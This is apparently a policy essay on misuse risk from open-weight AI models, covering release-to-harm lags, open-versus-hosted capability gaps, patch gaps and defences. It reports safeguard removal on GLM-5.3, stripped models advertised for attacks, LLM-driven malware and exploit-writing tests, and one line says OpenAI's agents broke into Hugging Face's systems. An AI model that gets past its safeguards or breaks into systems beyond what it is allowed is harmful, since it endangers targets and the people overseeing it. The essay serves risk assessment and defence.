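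The version of gpt-oss fine-tuned for biology improved on many tests, mainly because it no longer refused and had learned to use the browser better. OpenAI compared it with o3, a hosted model it had judged to be below its threshold for high risk. The fine-tuned model was one point better than o3 on one of OpenAI's internal tests and worse on the rest. On tests by the outside organisation SecureBio, the two were about equal on average. Both were worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

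The fine-tuned version was generally the strongest open-weight model, beating a version of DeepSeek's R1 with browsing by about three to five points on SecureBio's tests. However, OpenAI had not fine-tuned its rivals' models in the same way, so the comparison understates what an attacker could get from those models. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities available to the public but would not substantially advance them.

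Training for hacking achieved much less. The model improved slightly on difficult security puzzles, but the change was within the margin of error and the result was still below o3's. In simulated networks, where an attacker must chain many steps, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints. Other ways of raising the model's score, such as choosing the best of several possible actions, added at most four percentage points.

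Several things explain the difference. The released gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, so removing its refusals gained nothing. Browsing provided useful information in only 4% of cases. Most failures came from general faults: wasting time, mishandling tools or giving up on a promising approach too soon. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively for long tasks with tools, and extra practice on security puzzles did not fix these faults.

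When a developer has already used the best known methods, others have fewer easy gains left to find, so a test at release is more informative. But this experiment measured only what OpenAI could do with 2025 methods. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their scaffolding was simple and their training data limited, and that further training on documents they had filtered out might help an attacker. OpenAI also wanted to release the model, although it published enough detail for others to judge the experiment.

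### Whether old models can overtake much larger ones

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, expected later methods to keep improving existing models, but thought it unlikely that a model could "leapfrog" others trained with ten or a hundred times more compute. One reason is that some of these methods work better on larger models, so the models trained with more compute improve as well.

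The compute used for the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year at the time. By a rough calculation, a compute-equivalent gain of 5 is then worth a little over one year of growth, and a gain of 20 a little over two. An old model with new methods might therefore match one trained a year or two later without them.

The reasoning models are at most a partial counterexample, since a smaller model overtook a larger one only in math. The Stanford team's fine-tuned Qwen model scored 56.7% on the AIME, while OpenAI's o1-preview, which probably took far more compute to train, scored 44.6%. On the PhD-level science questions, o1-preview was still well ahead, with 73% to 60%.

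Hermes 4 shows the pattern more clearly. Its smallest version, with 14 billion weights, scored 55% on the AIME with reasoning switched on, while the 405-billion-weight version scored 11.4% with reasoning switched off. With reasoning switched on, the large version scored 81.9%. The comparison is imperfect because Nous Research built the small version on a newer Qwen model, but the scaffolding for telecommunications networks produced a similar result. Llama 3.1 405B with the scaffolding beat GPT-4o without it, by 45% to 25%. GPT-4o reached 82.5% with the same scaffolding, helped by prompts that the scaffolding's designers had written with GPT-4o in mind.

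Nvidia's success against R1 is also consistent with Heim and Koessler. Meta had used roughly ten times as much compute to train Llama 3.1 405B as DeepSeek had used for the model underlying R1. Nvidia's retraining brought out more of the capability that compute had produced.

So the limit predicts an old model's rank fairly well, provided that all the models get the new methods. It is much less useful for predicting what an old model can do in absolute terms, which Heim and Koessler accept can increase. Someone planning a crime needs a model that is good enough for the task, whether or not better ones exist. Heim and Koessler also wrote before the first reasoning models appeared, and warned that the main training phase might one day matter less.

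### Estimating the ceiling before release

The most direct estimate comes from fine-tuning the model as an attacker would, which is what OpenAI did. This approach covers only known methods, so researchers have looked for measures that depend less on what people can get out of a model at the time of testing.

Training compute is the easiest measure to obtain. A developer knows it before release and can estimate it before training starts. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could allow for future methods by adding a safety buffer of about a factor of ten, so that a model trained with 10²⁵ operations would count as if it had used 10²⁶. Davidson and colleagues had proposed a similar buffer for capability tests, with protective measures starting below the level that people currently consider dangerous.

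Training compute is a crude guide to capability, however. Better data and training algorithms let newer models do more with the same compute, so comparing models by compute works best when they are about the same age. It can also miss specialised systems. Heim and Koessler note that AI tools for particular biology tasks take about a hundredth as much compute to train as general models.

Prediction loss measures more directly what the training achieved. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the loss shows how well it predicts text it has not seen. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, the loss is

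L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A lower loss, L, is better. Researchers often report perplexity, which is e raised to the power L. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

This kind of test does not require the model to follow instructions, so refusals and clumsy prompts cannot hide its knowledge. Developers already use it to choose which models to build on. Qin and colleagues report that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, compared base models by their loss on code. DeepSeek has explored the loss on records of agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools.

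A model's abilities are hard to predict from its loss. Heim and Koessler point out that a steady fall in loss can bring a sudden jump in performance on a particular task. It is hard to know in advance where the jump will come. A model may also predict the record of someone else's successful work without being able to do the work itself.

Qin and colleagues tested whether base models could act as agents before anyone had trained them to follow instructions. They gave each model the first few steps of another model's attempt at a task, after checking that these did not reveal the solution, and let it continue. Their software ran each command the model wrote and added the result to the text. If the model kept repeating itself or tried to finish without changing anything, it received one short hint.

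They compared two base models with the finished versions their developers had released. The task was again to repair software faults, this time the full set of 500.

| Model | Base, one attempt | Base, at least one success in eight | Finished, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34.2% | 56.2% | 49.4% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.7% | 59.4% | 74.0% |

The base models already showed many of the necessary behaviours. Both tested their own work in more than three-quarters of attempts, but they seldom revised a repair properly after a failed test and often never submitted a solution. The finished models revised repairs and submitted solutions much more reliably. Further training may not account for the whole improvement, because the finished models ran in ordinary scaffolding, without the borrowed first steps given to the base models.

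The base models' scores only partly predicted how well the finished models would do. Qwen's base model scored higher with eight attempts than the finished model did with one, so its eight-attempt score would have been a cautious estimate. The same method would have underestimated the finished MiMo model by almost 15 points. The two base models were less than four points apart on a single attempt, but their finished versions were almost 25 points apart.

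## How long harmful use has taken to follow release

Before someone can use a released model in a crime, they have to want its help, adapt it to the job, afford the hardware and fit it into an operation that works. Any of these can take months or stop the plan altogether, so the delay between release and harmful use depends on people's motives and budgets as well as on the model's capabilities.

### From capability to harm

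The research group EleutherAI published GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights, in June 2021. The earliest known criminal product built on it is WormGPT, a chatbot without safeguards that its maker was selling on a hacking forum by June 2023. The security company SlashNext tested WormGPT that July and got a persuasive email pressing an account manager to pay a fake invoice. Much of the two-year lag was probably due to a lack of demand. GPT-J could already write emails in 2021, but criminals, like most people, saw what a chatbot could do for them only after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022.

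Adapting a model can mean removing its refusals, which now takes very little work. The nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 hacking tasks and biology tasks that could serve either medicine or weapons, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Its successor, GLM-5.3, has some safeguards, but Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) bypassed them between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, as described in their Anthropic report, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost of removing the safeguards at about $1,200.

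Teaching a model a specialty takes longer. In February 2023, Meta released an early Llama model with 13 billion weights under terms that prohibited military use. In June 2024, Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, a version they had fine-tuned on about 100,000 military dialogues for military questions and intelligence work.

Many people lack the hardware to run the largest models. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*), far more than an ordinary computer has. But Z.ai also published a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, with 320 billion weights (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, Flash's weights need 640 gigabytes. Compressing them to 4 bits reduces this to 160 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality.

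Each such reduction, and each fall in the price of memory, lets people with less money run the model. The blog post *a year to fix security*, by jyn, argues that almost anyone with some savings can already run Flash day and night, repeating attacks in a loop with hardly any supervision. That may exaggerate how well the model works alone, but failed attempts cost little when computing is cheap, since a two-day job on rented hardware costs only the rental for those days.

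A criminal who has only a model's weights must still fit the model into a working operation, which can be the hardest part of misusing it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that built automated workflows around Claude. Some workflows registered web domains and sent phishing emails, while others rebuilt the group's malware whenever security software detected it. People stepped in mainly to refine the workflows.

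Once someone has built such a workflow, however, others can copy it. Anthropic notes that public frameworks such as PentAGI give anyone who downloads them much of the same scaffolding. An operation that works with one model may need only modest changes to use the next, so this step could take much less time for future releases than for past ones.

Some crimes also need things that no model supplies. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects criminals to use fine-tuned open-weight models to conduct long romance and investment frauds in convincing everyday language. They would still need bank accounts to receive the money and a way to reach victims.

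### Known uses

Harmful use of Stable Diffusion, an image model, began almost immediately after Stability AI released it on August 22, 2022. Two days later, TechCrunch reported that people on 4chan were using it to make pornographic pictures of celebrities. People already wanted such pictures and could run the model on a gaming computer. Making and posting a picture was itself harmful, so misuse required no larger operation.

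Evidence of AI-made child sexual abuse imagery took longer to collect. In June 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn, a child-safety organisation, reported that realistic AI-made images were less than 1% of the abuse files in the communities Thorn had sampled, but that their share had grown steadily since August 2022. In October 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and has it removed, reported that 20,254 AI-made images had been posted to a single dark-web forum in one month. It examined the 11,108 most likely to be illegal and judged 2,978 of them criminal.

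The clearest example of an attack involving a language model came in July 2025, when Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, found malware called LameHug in emails to government bodies. The malware asked Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which Alibaba had released in November 2024, for commands to collect files and system information, then ran them. CERT-UA linked the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a Russian military hacking group. LameHug used the model through Hugging Face's hosted service, so the attackers did not have the privacy of running their own copy.

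In 2026, hackers took an interest in new releases within days. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on June 16, according to CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI. By June 25, users of Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get it to help with hacking, a security consultant told Axios (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). Z.ai published the GLM-5.3 weights on August 28. Hugging Face removed the stripped copy, which its uploader had advertised for cyberattacks, in October, so the copy appeared at most about two months after the release. Neither the forum discussions nor the advertisement proves that anyone carried out an attack.

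### Demonstrations

PromptLock, a ransomware prototype built by researchers at New York University, used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to write scripts that search and encrypt a victim's files. The security company ESET announced its discovery in August 2025, three weeks after OpenAI released the model, and called it the first known ransomware powered by AI. The researchers had not attacked anyone, so PromptLock shows what people could build with the model but is not a case of criminal use.

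Anthropic's September 2026 report on GLM-5.3 is also a demonstration. Fasano and colleagues compared the model with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations in April because of its hacking ability. In one test, the models had to write a complete exploit, a program that takes advantage of a known flaw, for the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Vonk reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could be due to chance. On a harder set of 100 tasks, which required taking full control of a program, GLM-5.3 scored 4% and Mythos Preview 6%. GLM-5.2 had scored zero.

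An Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 examine a popular browser for a day and gave the work less than an hour of attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Fasano and colleagues concluded that the model's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious hackers can do, though they accept that the model can also help defenders. The bypass techniques that worked on GLM-5.3 failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

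Anthropic sells hosted models and competes with Z.ai, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion, but other testers also found the model strong. Twelve days earlier, CAISI had called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking. The security company Irregular found that the model completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

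Epoch AI ran the most realistic test. Mozilla posts security fixes in the Firefox browser's public code before users receive them in an update. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 use these fixes to develop attacks on the version people were still using. The model received a copy of that version, simple tools and an opening instruction, then chose which flaws to attack and how (Cornelißen, 2026, *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*). It succeeded against all six versions current between September 17 and October 26, using about $1,000 of computing per version.

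Each attack on Firefox took 12 to 48 hours to develop, according to the Russian article *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026). Epoch AI spent about $100,000 trying to do the same to Chrome and failed. Criminals' failures seldom become public. A real attacker would also have had to bring Firefox users to the malicious page before Mozilla's update reached them. Lambert (2026) uses this point in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* to show that an exploit is only one step towards harm.

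The table lists the demonstrations last. Their lags show how fast researchers worked, and none of them harmed anybody.

| Model and release | First known use | Lag | Type and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, June 2021 | WormGPT on sale, by June 2023 | About 24 months | Criminal product; the seller named the base model, but no confirmed victim |
| Stable Diffusion, August 22, 2022 | Pornographic images of celebrities, by August 24, 2022 | Days | Actual harm; press report from the time |
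| Stable Diffusion, August 22, 2022 | Child abuse imagery, growing from August 2022 | Probably weeks or months | Actual harm; strong evidence of the images, weaker evidence of which model made them |
| Llama 13B, February 2023 | ChatBIT paper, June 2024 | About 16 months | Prohibited use; its makers' own paper, but no known deployment |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, November 2024 | LameHug, July 2025 | About 8 months | Attack; investigators recovered the malware |
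| GLM-5.2, June 16, 2026 | Hackers' forum discussions, by June 25, 2026 | 9 days | Interest only; one consultant's account |
| GLM-5.3, August 28, 2026 | Stripped copy advertised for attacks, by October 2026 | Two months at most | Advertisement; no known attack |
| gpt-oss-20b, August 5, 2025 | PromptLock, August 26, 2025 | 3 weeks | Demonstration; its makers confirmed it |
| GLM-5.3, August 28, 2026 | Anthropic's tests, published September 29, 2026 | 32 days at most | Demonstration; supported by other testers |

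### What goes unrecorded

Most dates in the table are when someone noticed the harmful use. CERT-UA could identify Qwen because LameHug contained requests naming the model. If the attackers had run Qwen on their own server and sent only the finished commands to the victims' computers, investigators might have found no sign of AI in the malware. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) describes the same difficulty in tracing attacks to a particular open-weight model.

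The developer of a hosted model sees much more of how it is used than anyone can see of downloaded weights. Anthropic, for example, could describe how criminals used one victim's stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and how a spy group's software tested whether the group's malware would escape detection. Public records therefore make hosted models look more dangerous, compared with downloaded ones, than they are. Anthropic's record is also incomplete, because it published only the most notable and novel cases it had found and cannot report those it missed.

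The table also omits failed attempts. A fraudster who spends a month on a model and gives up has no reason to tell anyone, so the table cannot show what share of attempts succeed. Models with no known misuse are missing too, because each entry is a known case of misuse traced back to a release.

For some products, the lag can't be measured because the base model, and therefore its release date, is unknown. De Gregorio mentions Xanthorox, an AI system that appeared on darknet forums in early 2025 and that its sellers presented as purpose-built for hacking. Its base model is unknown, but it still adds to the evidence of demand.

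The lag for the worst possible harms cannot be measured yet. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, makes predictions about an attack that it treats as still to come. A record without attacks is weak evidence about how often rare events occur. If such attacks occurred at random at a constant rate, five and a half years without one, roughly the time since GPT-J, would be compatible with any rate up to about 3/5.5, or 0.55 a year, at the usual 95% confidence level. That range includes one attack every two years. The models were also much less capable for most of that period, so the record is even weaker evidence about current ones.

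### Whether the lags are shortening

The lag for language models seems to have fallen from two years for GPT-J to days for GLM-5.2, but this compares a product on sale, WormGPT, with what is only talk on a forum about GLM-5.2. Criminals may also have talked about GPT-J within days, without anyone monitoring for it. Late detection makes the older lags look longer than they were, and security companies now actively search for AI misuse.

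Lags would appear to shrink even if nothing had changed, because of a statistical effect called right truncation. Suppose someone eventually misuses every model, and the misuse is equally likely to start at any time in the 24 months after release. The average lag for models released several years ago will be 12 months. For models released three months ago, any misuse seen so far must have started within those three months, so the average observed lag will be only six weeks. GLM-5.3 had been public for just over three months in early December 2026, so its observed lag could not yet be as long as LameHug's, let alone WormGPT's.

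A fairer comparison would measure the share of models above some level of ability that had a documented misuse within a year of release. Nobody could calculate this for 2026 models until late 2027, and the result would still depend on how hard people had looked for misuse.

There are nevertheless good reasons to expect shorter lags. Criminals already know what language models are useful for and have scaffolding ready, removing safeguards is cheap, and the latest open-weight models can write working exploits on the day of release. PromptLock and the GLM-5.3 tests show that a capable team now needs only weeks to turn new weights into a working attack. How quickly criminals do the same is uncertain, because LameHug is the only confirmed attack in the table that used a language model.

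This uncertainty matters for a dispute over GLM-5.3. About a month after Z.ai published the weights, Lambert argued that there was little public sign of any change, and that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had become an open-weight model in April. He presented this as a test of people who had predicted disaster. A run of disclosures of critical software flaws followed, which some called "Black October", and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions. At the end of the month, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

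The October events do not refute him. Defenders often find and disclose flaws, and he points out that cryptocurrency companies suffered large thefts long before then. A general rise in hacking also does not show which model was behind any one attack.

But the quiet first month did not give him much support either. Suppose someone thought GLM-5.3 was equally likely to cause serious harm within a year or to cause none. If the harm was equally likely to begin in any month and would be visible at once, even a harmful model would have an 11/12 chance of a quiet first month. That person should lower the probability of harm only from 50% to about 48%. The quiet month is, however, strong evidence against predictions of a catastrophe within weeks.

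### Whether the harm fades

Image models have the longest record of harmful use, and that use shows no sign of declining. When the Internet Watch Foundation returned to the same dark-web forum in 2024, it found more than 3,500 new criminal AI-made images. It also began to find videos, 13 in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. These counts are a poor measure of the total because they depend on where the analysts looked and how much time they had. But differences in searching alone can't easily explain such a large increase in videos.

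The counts also combine the output of many models, and the first Stable Diffusion could not make videos. They show that this kind of harm has continued, but not how much of it still comes from the weights published in 2022.

There is separate evidence that people kept using the early versions. Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. Many users who wanted such images stayed with version 1.5, released a month earlier, and kept fine-tuning it. The company Runway removed its official copy of 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024, but other copies remained available. An old model can stay in use for years if its replacements are worse at the harmful task, even when they are better at everything else.

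WormGPT lasted a much shorter time. Its maker closed it in August 2023 after press attention, about two months after it went on sale, and GPT-J was soon obsolete. But in 2025, the security company Cato Networks found newer chatbots sold as WormGPT that ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, and on Grok, a hosted model from xAI. Sellers had switched to better models, so misuse of GPT-J could end while the trade it had helped to start continued.

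## Substitutes, newer models and defences

An old release such as GPT-J stops adding harm once criminals have an equally good alternative or their targets have learned to defend themselves, even if every copy still works.

### Marginal risk and its baseline

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues reviewed research on how people might misuse open-weight models. They concluded that most of it didn't assess marginal risk, which is the risk that publishing a model adds to what people could already do without it. For example, showing that a model can write a phishing email doesn't show that publishing the model makes phishing worse, since criminals could already write such emails themselves, copy old ones or ask a hosted model.

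Kapoor and colleagues proposed assessing the risk added by open weights in stages. An analyst describes the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then finds out how much of this harm happens without open-weight models and how well existing defences cope. Next, the analyst presents evidence of the risk that open weights add and assesses how hard it would be to defend against. The analyst should also state any assumptions, so that others can see where they disagree.

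They analysed two threats. They judged the marginal risk of automated searches for software flaws to be low, partly because other tools already did this and defenders could use the models too. For fake nude images of real people, they found that open-weight models had already added considerable risk and that good defences were hard to find.

The first judgement was reasonable for the models of early 2024. By September 2026, GLM-5.3 could write complete exploits on its own, so an analyst following the same stages might well reach a different conclusion. Estimates of marginal risk go out of date, much as capability tests do.

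How much another open-weight model would help a criminal also depends on what they are trying to do. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes a hacker who gave Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 vague instructions and let them do most of the technical work. According to the article, the same person could now get as much automation from Qwen 3.6 running on their own machine. If so, another open-weight model of similar ability would add little for this hacker, though it could still help someone attempting a harder job. The hosted Claude and GPT models were only partial substitutes for an open-weight model, because their developers could have noticed the hacker and closed the account.

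The comparison is harder to interpret when the baseline consists of earlier open releases. Suppose a type of fraud succeeds 1% of the time without AI, and each of ten successive open-weight models raises the success rate by one percentage point. Each developer can truthfully report that its model added only one point to the existing rate. Together the models have raised the rate from 1% to 11%, although no one ever decided to accept an increase of that size.

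OpenAI made this kind of comparison when it measured its fine-tuned gpt-oss against existing open-weight models. This is the right starting point for a developer deciding about one model, because withholding that model would not remove the others. But developers also respond to one another, and each release becomes part of the baseline for the next company's decision. A government that wants to know the overall effect of open release needs a fixed baseline, such as what people could do before any of these models existed.

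The marginal risk of an open-weight release also depends on how soon an equally capable open-weight model would have appeared anyway. If one would have appeared four months later, the earlier release adds at most four months of misuse, plus any lasting damage done in that time.

### How far open-weight models trail hosted ones

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it found the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. Open-weight models lagged by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

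The result depends on the meaning of "significantly". Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results. It used a lenient standard, under which an open-weight model had caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. When the open-weight model had to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

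The true gap may be larger still. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones, and that leading companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an article on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that some tests may overstate the gap, because testers who want to keep their questions secret sometimes run Chinese models through other companies' servers, which may serve a degraded version.

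For assessing misuse risk, the gap in a specific dangerous skill is more useful than the general gap. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a British and American test of cyberattack ability in July 2026, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. Three weeks later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find vulnerabilities through practice in controlled environments. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. One company's training choices can therefore change how far open-weight models trail in a specific skill, even if the general gap stays the same.

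A single test can also overstate a model's ability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, October 2026) used a version of Epoch AI's index built from cybersecurity tests. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model, with 160 points. That put it between GPT-5.4 (157 points, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162 points, released in April). The best hosted models had reached 171 by then. Mantell and Stewart advise caution because some of the scores come from only a few tests.

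This estimate counts back from October, but GLM-5.3's weights had been public since August 28, when the model was four to six months behind the two GPT models on either side of it. Published estimates disagree partly because some measure the lag between release dates, which is fixed, while others measure it against the present, so it grows until a better open-weight model appears.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the two open-weight models most likely to be in the lead when they came out. The first part had 70 separate tasks, such as analysing a program without its source code or breaking weak encryption. Some needed only a technical background, while the eight hardest called for more than ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at every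 task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it.

In the second part, the models had to break into simulated computer networks. One of these, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and had never been among the best models at hacking.

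AISI concluded that open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. It relied less on the simulated network tests because there were few networks and none had defenders trying to stop the attack. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so they may be slightly closer to the frontier than the tests suggest.

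By late 2026, models had become much more capable, but the gap between open and closed ones had changed little. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's model, whose weights came out in November, performed about as well on three new simulated networks as Anthropic's June model.

People use these figures to argue both for and against open release. If hosted models could do the same things several months earlier, an open release does not introduce a new ability. But the hosted models came with monitoring and account bans, so the gap also shows how soon people can get the ability without these controls. A shorter gap makes the ability less novel and gives defenders less time to prepare for its unsupervised use.

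### When users move to newer models

For less than three months, GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model for hacking. AISI calls Kimi K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach the level of Mythos 5, so from November an ambitious attacker had reason to switch to it. Harm that depends on GLM-5.3 in particular should then fall, even if total harm rises.

Not everyone switches to a better model when one is available. Epoch AI's index gives gpt-oss-120b a score of 141, below the 146 of a Qwen model that Alibaba had published eleven days earlier, yet the OpenAI model has remained popular. People also choose a model for its price, size, licence or the tools they have built around it. Since nobody can withdraw the weights, a criminal with a working operation never has to switch.

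A weaker model can stay in use for a long time because it costs less. At the developers' advertised prices, one full attempt at AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run the DeepSeek model 38 times for the price of one GLM-5.2 run. Extra runs don't help with steps the cheaper model can't do, but that model may be the better choice for simple attacks on many poorly protected targets.

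How fast a model becomes obsolete also depends on the kind of harm. Someone trying to break into a well-defended company needs a model that keeps up with the ones its security staff use. Someone making abusive pictures has no defenders to keep up with, so a model that was good enough in 2022 is still good enough, as the long use of early Stable Diffusion versions suggests.

An open-weight model becomes obsolete only if developers keep releasing better ones. If they all stopped, Kimi K3.1 Pro would remain the best choice for people who want to avoid supervision, and its marginal risk would stop shrinking. The argument that an old release hardly matters because newer ones are better therefore depends on those newer releases, which bring risks of their own.

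### Adaptation buffers

Defences differ because they can reduce the total harm. In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former member of OpenAI's board, introduced the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between a dangerous capability first appearing in any AI system and becoming widely available. The first system to reach a new level of capability is usually expensive, and one of a few companies controls it. Others then learn to reach the same level at lower cost, until almost anyone can. Toner doubts that governments could prevent this spread without very intrusive controls, so she wants them to use the buffer to strengthen society's defences.

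Defenders get a head start only if the first model with a new ability is hosted. If its developer publishes the weights, everyone gets the ability at once. The measured gap of several months between hosted and open models therefore results from companies' decisions to keep their best models on their own servers, as well as from their technical lead.

A recent test case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, 143 days before Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights. Fasano and colleagues report that, between those dates, organisations selected by Anthropic used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 accounted for the last two weeks of the delay.

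The figure of 10,000 is the number of flaws discovered, and discovering a flaw protects nobody until a programmer writes a fix and users install it. Anthropic also has an interest in presenting its restricted release as a success. Still, without those months, attackers could have searched for the same flaws at the same time as defenders.

The start and end of a buffer are both hard to date. A company may have a capability for some time before announcing it, and the date when that capability becomes widely available depends on what hardware people can afford. A criminal group can rent the hardware for GLM-5.3 long before a model of similar ability fits on a home computer, so defenders have more time to prepare for attackers with less money.

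### What the Firefox study shows about patching

Even when defenders have a fix, it takes time to reach users, a delay called the patch gap. Working out a flaw from its fix used to take an expert a long time, but Ament and colleagues had GLM-5.3 develop Firefox attacks that exploited the patch gap, each in at most two days.

Mozilla ships an update every week, which is fast for the software industry but can still leave users exposed for several days after an attacker has a working exploit. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the company normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. This precaution is less useful when a model can learn enough from the fix itself to build an exploit.

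Other software has the same problem. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 21 security patches for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, and the model produced eight complete attacks before Microsoft's automatic update service would have updated a single device. The service takes seven days to reach 90% of registered devices and eleven days to force a restart, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours not weeks to build exploits*.

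Against the most recent versions of Firefox, GLM-5.3 also needed a second, unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, and the October 27 update removed it, which should make later attacks of this kind harder. The $1,000 per version also excludes preparation, and the researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work in total. GLM-5.3 failed against Chrome, but they think better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

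The buffer after Mythos Preview thus gave defenders time to repair many individual flaws, but it did not close the patch gap. To close it, companies must change how they publish software. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and moving them more quickly from test versions to the public release. These changes would protect users against future models as well as GLM-5.3.

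A patch makes an attack useless against everyone who has installed the patch, but attackers can still use the model to look for other flaws. An old model becomes harmless only if defenders can find and repair every flaw it can find. They have a good chance if they use stronger models than the attackers do. Better elicitation also helps, and Mozilla credits its recent success partly to improved techniques for steering models and filtering their output. After the best hosted models have searched a browser for months, it may have few flaws left that GLM-5.3 could find. But new code brings new flaws, so defenders have to keep searching.

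Open-weight models also help defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. The network company Cisco has published open-weight models that search code for vulnerabilities. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions of others. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers that overstated because, he says, a hospital can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

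Both are plausible, but for different targets. A large technology company can update its own servers within hours and pay people to watch them. A hospital may depend on old equipment that it cannot take out of service, so a flaw can stay unpatched there for years after a fix is published. An old model would remain useful against such targets long after it had stopped working against Firefox.

Lambert is fairly optimistic about the outcome. In October 2026, security specialists who respond to attacks were overstretched, which he took as a sign that the system was working. He expects the number of newly disclosed vulnerabilities to keep rising for a long time before levelling off. He also expects the software industry to adopt expensive new ways of working. His argument is strongest for companies that can afford these changes.

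### Why biology is different

Software vulnerabilities come from human mistakes, which developers can correct with regular updates. The human body can't be updated this way, so if an AI model helped someone work out how to make a dangerous pathogen, the method would probably still work thirty years later. The danger can even grow as immunity declines. Most people alive today have no immunity to smallpox, because routine vaccination ended around the world after the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

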